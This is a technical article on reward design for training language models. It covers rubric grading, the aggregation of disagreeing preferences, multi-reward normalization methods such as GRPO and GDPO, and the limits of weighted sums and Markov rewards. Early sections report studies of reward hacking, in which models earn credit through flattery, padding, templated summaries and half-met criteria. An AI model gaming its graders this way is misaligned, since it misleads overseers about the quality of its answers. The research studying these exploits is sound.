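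A rubric with two essential items and one of each other kind has a total weight of 3.9. An answer that leaves out one essential fact but meets everything else scores 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74. An answer that includes both essential facts but misses the important and optional items also scores 0.74, because the weights of those two items, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to the weight of one essential item. A doctor might consider the first answer dangerous and the second only brief.

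Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums could be brittle. They got their best results by giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a grader's overall score without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the grader in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain could come from answers that happened to suit that grader. This is a less likely explanation for the relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

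Several of the same researchers later examined this risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as grader and had three stronger models check the grades. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

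The graders often gave full credit for meeting half of a requirement, such as naming a drug when the item also required the dose. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other kept improving.

A better grader didn't fix what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the model as it was before this training. Completeness had improved, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to criteria that check whether something is present. Such a criterion rewards a model for adding another claim but not for checking whether the claim is true. The evidence is correlational, and all the judges were language models.

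Similar problems appear in other work on rubrics. In early training runs for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the common exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", regardless of the content. It proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template is rewarded less reliably. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) recommends rubrics partly as a complement to automatic checks, because checking the final answer can't detect bad reasoning that leads to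 a correct result.

### One score for people who disagree

A score gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The gap is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards that answer or 73% firmly want it and 27% firmly reject it. In principle, an evenly divided group should produce a gap near zero. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models often gave contested pairs of answers gaps similar to those for pairs people agreed on, even after training on every person's label.

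Averaging can also pick an answer when most people prefer another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across all five people, red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Ranking the colours by these totals is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that under certain conditions a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers in the same order. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to these votes gives red 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only two of the five do.

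Green changes the winner even though nobody ranked it first. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. A learned reward can therefore depend on which other answers the contractors happened to see.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the Bradley–Terry training formula can restore agreement with majority preferences when those preferences form a consistent ranking. Sometimes, though, different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no scores for A, B and C can match all three preferences.

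Majority preference also doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose seven people out of ten get 1 unit of benefit from answer A and none from B, while the other three get 10 from B and none from A. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 51% of the comparisons, but its average benefit is 0.7, compared with 3 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the actual average. A model that always gave A would have a distortion of 4.3 here. The paper describes the usual reward model as serving a "mythical" representative user.

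One alternative is to estimate a separate reward for each person and then combine them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) offers a family of rules for this, some of which give most weight to whoever is worst off. But such rules need a common zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose one person scores A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The lower score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so a rule that protects the worst-off person picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second person's scores doesn't change that person's predicted choices, but the lower scores become 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The sum of the scores is higher for A both times. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that only a weighted sum, plus an optional constant, gives the same best policy for every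 set of rewards that fits the comparisons, though someone still has to choose how much weight each person gets.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) instead predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people may be judging by something missing from the reward model's input, such as their own circumstances. Training can then avoid answers that some of them would rate very badly.

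To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so their data seldom showed where people disagreed. They suggested giving more weight to labels from members of a minority group when a text affects that group most, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They added that a model built for one group could still affect everyone else.

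## Training a language model on two rewards at once

Software can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems without a reward model or a rubric. Developers usually want more than a right answer, so they check several things and add up the results. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, with two rewards based on simple rules. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, and a format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Other developers have since added rewards for short answers, safe behaviour and code that runs without errors.

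The warehouse robot's training method only subtracted a baseline from the weighted sum before updating the weights. DeepSeek's method also divides the result. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, found that this division can erase differences that the designer meant to reward.

### From group scores to advantages

The method is GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. After scoring a group of answers to one question, the training procedure computes

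advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages similar in size across questions. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO limits each update much as PPO does.

Suppose a group has only two answers, which score 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Now suppose there are two rewards, 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format, and the answers score 0 and 2 in total. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same result. When the other answer scores 0, an answer that meets both criteria gets the same advantage as an answer that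 meets only one.

Larger groups lose less information. In a group of four answers with totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22, so the best answer stands out. The two middle answers still get the same advantage, even if one is correct but untidy and the other is tidy but wrong. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding up rewards before normalizing them discards information about how they traded off. This loss is sometimes acceptable, because a designer who gives two rewards equal coefficients has declared them equally valuable.

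### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two steps. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies GRPO's formula to each reward separately, multiplies each result by that reward's weight and adds the products. It then subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation, both calculated across the whole batch, meaning all the answers to all the questions in that update. This last step keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

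| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, bad format | Wrong, good format | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Wrong, bad format | Correct, good format | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Wrong, good format | Correct, good format | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

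In the second row, the better answer gains 0.71 for accuracy and 0.71 for format, so GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly as an answer that is better on only one criterion. In the last row, each answer earns a different reward. The correct answer gains 0.71 for accuracy and loses 0.71 for format, which cancel out, and the model learns nothing from the pair under either method.

This cancellation can also happen in larger groups, although Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise. In their example, two answers out of three earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal coefficients the advantages are all zero, because the first reward contributes +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15. The same thing happens whenever there are two pass-or-fail rewards and every answer earns exactly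 one of them. Unequal coefficients, or a third reward, can make the advantages non-zero.

With separate normalization, a coefficient has an effect only if it is applied after the division by the standard deviation. If the warehouse designer raised the penalty for a collision from 50 to 500 before the division, the standard deviation would also grow tenfold and the normalized reward would stay the same. Separate normalization therefore helps when rewards come in unrelated units. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without reference answers, using one reward for agreement among a model's answers and another for its confidence in its own words. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, accuracy fell and the confidence reward dominated the gradient by a factor of about ten.

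The drawback is that the rate at which one reward trades off against the other now differs from question to question, because it depends on how much each reward varies within the group.

### Tool calls and short solutions

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model writes requests for other software to carry out. They trained two models from the Qwen family on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the names and values in the request matched a reference. The results below are averages over five training runs, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test. Model sizes are in billions of connection weights.

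| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

A simpler possible repair is to leave out the division, as some developers do, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the format. A likely reason is that the two rewards differ in scale. When all the answers to a question contain equally good requests, they differ only in format, by 1 point. The division scales that difference up to match the larger differences on other questions.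 Without the division, it stays small next to gaps of several points.

The mathematics experiments rewarded two competing goals, giving a model 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion connection weights, on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on five sets of questions. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

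The largest accuracy gap between GDPO and GRPO was for the smallest model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, where GDPO scored 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. After about 400 training steps, the GRPO model began to lose accuracy and its longest answers grew longer, while the GDPO model kept improving. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling, and the AIME set has just 30 problems, so 3 percentage points is about one problem. The same model scored 29.8% before any of this training, when 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit, so training with GDPO made its answers shorter but not more accurate.

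### Why halving a coefficient changed so little

A designer who cares more about correct answers than short ones might lower the coefficient for length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the coefficient for correctness at 1. When they cut the length coefficient from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers rose from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. A clear change appeared only at 0.25, where the shares were 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

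They attribute this to stopping early being easier than solving competition problems, so a model can learn it much faster. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped as the length reward climbed close to its maximum within about 100 steps.

GRPO's formula also cancels the length coefficient on problems the model can't solve, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong and half of them are short. With a length coefficient of 1, the short answers score 1 and the long ones 0. With a coefficient of 0.5, they score 0.5 and 0. The standard deviation halves too, so the advantages are ±0.97 in both cases, and the smaller coefficient raises the probability of short wrong answers just as much.

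GDPO applies the coefficient after the first division, so it weakens the length reward in that group. The batch step can partly undo this because it rescales all the advantages together. Once nearly every answer is short, the answers within most groups get the same length reward, and the coefficient has no effect in those groups.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Another way to put correctness first is to change the reward itself. Liu and colleagues gave the point for length only to correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct but long one scores 1, and a correct and short one scores 2. This works more like the multiplied driving reward in *CaRL* than a weighted sum of two independent scores. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all score 0 and the reward doesn't push the model to be brief.

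| 7-billion model on AIME, both coefficients at 1 | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy above its level before training and still removed most of the overlong answers. It shortened answers less than the separate reward did, as expected on an exam where many answers are wrong and so get no reward for being short.

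The coefficient also began to matter. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25 in three steps, the share of overlong answers under GRPO rose from 29% to 38%, 44% and 51%. Under GDPO, the share jumped from 12% to 32% at the first step and then barely changed, so the control was still rather coarse. Part of GDPO's lead also depended on the coefficient. Averaged over the five tests, GRPO with a coefficient of 0.25 was slightly more accurate than GDPO with a coefficient of 1 (70.6% against 70.4%), but 20.2% of its answers were too long, compared with 4.9% for GDPO.

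On programming problems, the same model received one reward for the share of tests its code passed and a conditional reward for length. Code from the GDPO-trained model passed 1 to 3 percentage points more tests than code from the GRPO-trained model on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a third reward for code that ran without errors, GDPO's code crashed less often than GRPO's, but the two passed almost the same share of tests. The third reward reduced crashes in GDPO's code but also lowered its share of tests passed by 0.2 to 3.3 points compared with using two rewards.

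*What Broke & Why* (2026), a record of practical lessons from training runs, gives similar advice about conditional rewards. It reports four attempts at GDPO-style training, and none beat a single reward in which the side rewards depended on correctness. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence against separate normalization.

### Letting the reward weights change

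The methods described so far keep the coefficients fixed throughout training. Several research groups instead have software adjust them as the model learns. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this before GDPO appeared, in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, partly because fixed weighted sums cannot reach some trade-offs. They rewarded mathematical answers for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, mostly with a model of 8 billion connection weights.

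The more successful method computes a separate gradient for each reward at every step. A reward has more influence if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others, and its coefficient then grows. The update multiplies each coefficient by an exponential of this influence, then rescales the coefficients to add up to 1. If two coefficients start at 0.5 and the exponents are 0.2 and −0.2, they become 0.60 and 0.40.

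In training, the coefficient for conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The model had quickly learned to be brief, and its accuracy had more room to improve. Lu and colleagues compared averages over each run's best trade-offs. Under GRPO, the changing coefficients gave 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for fixed, equal coefficients. Under the leave-one-out method, they gave shorter answers than every fixed setting, but one fixed setting was one percentage point more accurate.

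Their other method keeps the designer's coefficients and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor rises when the latest version of the model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. With REINFORCE, this improved all three scores for two of the three starting settings, but it lowered accuracy and clarity for the balanced one. In GRPO's standard formula the factor should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any multiplier that the whole group shares. The differences that Lu and colleagues report under GRPO may therefore be due to chance or to some other term in the objective.

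Computing a gradient for each reward is slow. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that it increased the time for a training step on a 3-billion-parameter model from 119 seconds to 344. Their own method, stage-aware weighting, took 122 seconds. It uses only the scores in the current batch, and makes each reward's coefficient proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean. If 90% of answers have the right format and 50% are correct, these ratios are 0.33 and 1, so format gets 25% of the total weight and correctness 75%. A weakness, which they acknowledge, is that adding a constant to a reward changes the ratio. Scoring format as 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1 would reduce its share to 14%.

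Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, look at how far each reward is from its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO and multiplies each coefficient by

(1 − average reward as a share of its range)^γ

where a larger γ cuts nearly mastered rewards more sharply. With γ = 0.75, the same averages of 90% and 50% give factors of 0.18 and 0.59, which is a split of 23% to 77% and close to SAW's.

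The difference from GDPO is easiest to see in a group where almost every answer earns one of the rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format and 8 are correct, including the badly formatted one. Suppose also that these averages hold for the whole batch. The table scales each method's advantages so that a correct, well-formatted answer gets +1.

| Method | Correct answer, bad format | Wrong answer, good format |
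|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| GDPO | −2.28 | −0.59 |
| GDPO with SAW | 0 | −0.88 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | +0.18 | −0.90 |

Format slips are rare here, so the standard deviation of the format reward is small and GDPO penalizes a single slip very heavily. It pushes down the correct but badly formatted answer almost four times as hard as the wrong ones. He et al. regard the remaining variation in a mastered reward as noise, which GDPO scales up to the size of a real signal. A small change in a quality score may be noise, but a missing tag can be a real failure if other software has to read the answer, and a designer might then prefer GDPO's heavy penalty. SA-MRPO, by contrast, makes the badly formatted answer slightly more probable. Wang et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a mastered skill will survive, although the skill's coefficient recovers if its average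 score falls.

### Where the results disagree

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling with models of 1.5 and 3 billion connection weights. The model learned to make correct requests within about 30 steps and the format only afterwards, so designers can't assume that format is always easier to learn. SAW raised the smaller model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. It raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 points with GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW added 0.6 points out of 20 to GRPO and 0.3 to GDPO, but the same language model graded the summaries in training and testing.

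SA-MRPO beat GDPO on accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. Each comparison was based on one training run. Its answers also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues then compared eight versions of a 7-billion-weight model on four mathematics tests, with two or three runs for each trained version.

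| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO beat the untrained model, which used more than twice as many tokens. Two other recent methods, one that sets coefficients by the variance of each reward and one that handles conflicting rewards, scored about 40%, below GDPO. SAW and SA-MRPO produced answers about 75% longer than GDPO's, so much of their advantage over it may come from a different compromise between score and length. Comparing SAW with SA-MRPO is fairer on length, but the 2.5-point gap between them is small when scores vary by about 2 points from run to run.

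*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards but changes what GRPO divides by. It replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. A reward measured on a large scale can then no longer dominate the denominator. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5. Totals of 0 and 2 also give ±0.5, because the two rewards rise together, so the correlations add up to 4 and the denominator is 2. The method therefore doesn't restore the distinction that motivated GDPO. For each question, it moves the connection weights in the same direction as GRPO and changes only the size of the step.

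It still did well in its inventors' tests. On programming tasks with seven rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5% of problems on average across four benchmarks, against 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained models to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On a security test that the models hadn't trained on, the method raised the 7-billion model's combined score for usefulness and resistance to attack from 42.0% to 47.9%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 31.4%. If a method that only resizes the steps can outperform GDPO, some of the gains that researchers credit to a better mix of rewards may come from how strongly each question counts.

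Correlated rewards cause a different problem after separate normalization. Two rewards that nearly duplicate each other, such as one for code that compiles and one for code that runs, together affect training more than either coefficient suggests. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to sum rewards that accounts for this. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) addresses rewards that vary in only a few groups by setting the coefficients so that every reward contributes equally to the overall strength of the advantages. This can conflict with SA-MRPO's aim, because when a model has nearly mastered a format, few groups contain a formatting error, and equalizing the contributions would raise the coefficient for format when SA-MRPO lowers it.

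Even basic comparisons of GRPO and GDPO give different results in different studies. In NVIDIA's tool-calling tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO. On a newer version of the same benchmark, He and colleagues found GRPO ahead by 0.7 points with a model of the same size. Hu and colleagues found the two methods within 0.2 points of each other in programming tests for every model up to 3 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues found a gap of more than 9 points in mathematics tests.

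All of these experiments used models with between 0.5 and 8 billion connection weights, which is small for 2026, and size could affect the ranking. When Lu and colleagues tried their methods on two other 8-billion-weight models, shortening the answers consistently made them less accurate, and changing the coefficients helped little. They suspect that the models lacked the capacity to learn both goals or had already reached their limit before this training began. A larger model might give answers that are both short and correct, so the choice of coefficients would matter less.

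## Deep Sea Treasure: goals that no weighted sum selects

For some goals, no choice of coefficients in a weighted sum makes the intended behaviour score highest, whether a designer sets them by hand or software adjusts them during training. Researchers often demonstrate this with a small test problem called Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine can travel to any one of ten treasures, and the ones farther away are worth more. Each trip gets one score for treasure and another for time, and the time score drops by a point with every step.

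A longer trip brings more treasure but takes more time, so no trip beats another on both. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes like these, where no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Scalarization turns the objectives into a single number so that ordinary training methods can handle them, and it is called linear when that number is a weighted sum.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained a version of Q-learning on this problem with 11 pairs of weights, going from all the weight on time to all of it on treasure in steps of 0.1. Over ten repetitions, the program settled on only two of the ten trips, the ones to the nearest and farthest treasures.

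With rewards discounted by 10% per step, the nearest treasure earns 1 for treasure and −1 for time, while the farthest, 19 steps away, earns 18.61 and −8.64. A treasure 17 steps away earns 13.71 and −8.33. For any positive weights on treasure and time, either the nearest or the farthest treasure has a higher weighted sum than this one.

| Weight on treasure | Nearest, 1 step | 17 steps | Farthest, 19 steps |
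|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.40 | −1.72 | −0.47 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.49 | +2.26 |

At a treasure weight of about 0.303, the nearest and farthest trips tie at −0.39. The 17-step trip scores −1.66 there, so testing more weights would not have found it. Hypervolume, a standard measure of how well a method covers the Pareto front, barely reflects this problem. The two trips reached 97% of the highest possible hypervolume because they lie at opposite ends of the front.

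Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarization, which ranks actions by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, with the smallest ranked first. The ideal point is set slightly better than the best score on each objective. This method can in principle select a middling trip, but the program ended up with only three of the ten. One likely reason is that Q-learning builds its predictions one step at a time, while the largest shortfall depends on the whole trip, including the time already spent.

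Pareto Q-learning found nine solutions. It uses no weights during training. For each situation and action, it keeps a set of possible returns, each with a treasure score and a time score, and discards a return only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A person can then choose from the finished list. It also settled sooner, after about 60,000 steps instead of 150,000. But it stores these sets in a table, which grew too large for the researchers' other problem, a set of four rooms with three kinds of object to collect. On that problem, linear weights found more solutions than Chebyshev scalarization did (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the text). How much a weighted sum misses therefore depends on the shape of the Pareto front.

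### Why no pair of weights works

To see why, suppose the warehouse robot has three ways to spend a shift, each with separate scores for speed and safety. The designer weights speed by w and safety by 1 − w.

| Speed and safety | Weighted sum | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10w | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 − 10w | 0 |

The weighted sums of the two extreme shifts always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced shift always gets 4, so it never has the highest sum. But a designer who wants to maximize the worse score would choose the balanced shift.

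If the balanced shift earned 6 and 6, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. No w selects it when it falls below the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through 5 and 5. In Deep Sea Treasure, the whole middle of the Pareto front lies below such a line.

The robot could flip a coin each morning to choose between the two extremes. Over many shifts it would average 5 for speed and 5 for safety, which beats the balanced shift on both. Someone who cares only about monthly totals should prefer the coin. The limit on weighted sums matters when each shift counts individually, because every shift chosen by coin still scores 0 on either speed or safety. It also matters when the policy must be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation.

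A weighted sum won't reliably produce the coin flip either. With equal weights, the flip and both extremes all score 5, so where the policy ends up depends on chance, as it did with the tied reckless and careful runs. With any other weights, one extreme scores highest.

The designer can easily solve the problem in this small example by setting the robot's reward to the worse of its two scores, which gives rewards of 0, 4 and 0. This reward is still a single number, but it is no longer a weighted sum. A task with many steps is harder, because the worse total is known only at the end and the designer has to give rewards along the way.

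### Two rooms and two buttons

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some tasks, even when there are no separate objectives to combine.

Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. A machine alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer accepts a policy if it uses a different colour in each room, so red-green and green-red are fine, but red-red and green-green are not.

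Suppose the designer assigns a reward to each of the four combinations of room and button. Red-green collects the rewards for red in the first room and green in the second, and green-red collects the other two. Together, these two acceptable policies collect all four rewards, and so do the two unacceptable ones, red-red and green-green. Since every policy visits the rooms at the same times, the returns of each pair add up to the same total. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the rewards make red-green and green-red tie for the highest return, red-red and green-green also get that return.

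A more familiar task of this kind is to pick any direction on a grid and keep moving that way. Abel and colleagues point out that no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

They also wrote an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each policy would visit each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring the acceptable policies to earn higher returns than the others produces a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve quickly. They tested the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express, and the share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies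 became less alike.

The two-room proof assumes that the reward can't depend on what happened before. If the state also records the colour of the last button pressed, the designer can give 1 point whenever the new colour differs from it. Red-green and green-red then earn a point at every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes this reply, citing later work by Abel and others that resolves the counterexample by adding to the state. For the grid, adding the previous direction is enough.

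A machine that makes 20 choices between two buttons has more than a million possible histories (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and a reward that depended on every detail of them would be very hard to learn from. But many tasks require remembering only a little of the history, like the single colour here. A language model's grader usually has the history already, because it reads the whole answer before assigning a score. It can, for example, reward an answer for using two different methods without rewarding either method alone.

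### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked what a Markov reward can express when the designer starts with several objectives. They required the reward to rank all policies in the order the designer wants. The designer could always meet a weaker standard, making one chosen deterministic policy the best, by giving 1 point for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

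Under that standard, they proved that if any Markov reward reproduces a rule for combining objectives, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. This rules out most other ways of combining them, including "maximize the worse score". The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

Skalse and Abate apply the rule to average scores, so the robot's coin flip gets 5, the balanced shift 4 and each extreme 0. But under a single reward, a coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes' rewards, so it can't rank above both extremes, whatever rewards they get. A reward of 4 for the balanced shift and 0 for each extreme therefore matches the designer's wishes about single shifts but not about averages.

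A weighted sum can't express strict priorities either. Suppose a designer wants as few collisions as possible and cares about parcels only to break ties. Even with a penalty of a million points per collision, the sum favors accepting a one-in-ten-million increase in the chance of a collision for one extra parcel, because the added risk lowers the expected score by 0.1 points and the parcel adds 10. A larger penalty only reduces how much added risk a parcel can outweigh.

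The same paper considers attitudes to risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe this preference by applying a function that flattens out at high values, such as a square root. The guaranteed points are then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the square root has to apply to the total. If the software took the square root of each reward as it arrived, five separate rewards of 1 would still add up to 5, while a single reward of 5 would shrink to 2.24. Skalse and Abate proved that no choice of step-by-step rewards avoids this problem in general. With a discount of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put every possible run in the same order, the returns under one are a shifted and rescaled copy of the returns under the other.

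Some environments are exceptions. If the possible runs branch like a tree, so that each state reveals everything that led to it, the designer can give each run any total reward. This is the memory reply again, except that the environment's states already record the history.

Some instructions concern what a machine could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. The warehouse robot doesn't have to go back, but it must not roll down a ramp that it can't climb. In any one known building, an ordinary reward can express this by penalizing every state from which the robot can't return. Unless the instruction is trivial, no single reward can express it in all buildings, because whether a ramp is a trap depends on the rest of the building. Listing the traps in advance also requires the kind of detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed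 to make unnecessary.

None of this prevents a neural network from learning these tasks. Skalse and Abate note that specialized methods already exist for strict priorities, limits and risk. They also outline a method for any smooth function of the average scores, which computes the gradient of the function itself. Suppose the designer wants the largest product of two average scores, which currently stand at 8 and 2. By the rules of calculus, the gradient of the product is

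2 × gradient of the first score + 8 × gradient of the second

Training still adjusts the connection weights using a weighted sum, but the current scores determine its coefficients. The objective with the lower score counts four times as much as the other until it catches up, and if both reach 5, they count equally. A rule that no fixed weighted sum can express may therefore need only a small change to the training software.

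But a more expressive goal can be harder to train on. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying goals. One of them, the reward machine, gives the reward a small memory that changes as the task proceeds. They found no option that was both highly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. Several could each express a task that the others couldn't, so a designer can't just pick the most expressive one.

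### When one number is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences among possible histories, including gambles between them, if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | In plain words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal | Justice and mercy both matter, and neither ranks above, below or equal to the other |
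| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Deliver as much as possible, with a limit on average collisions |
| Continuity | For any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good | Avoid any risk of a collision, whatever it costs in parcels |
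| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | Press a different colour in each room |

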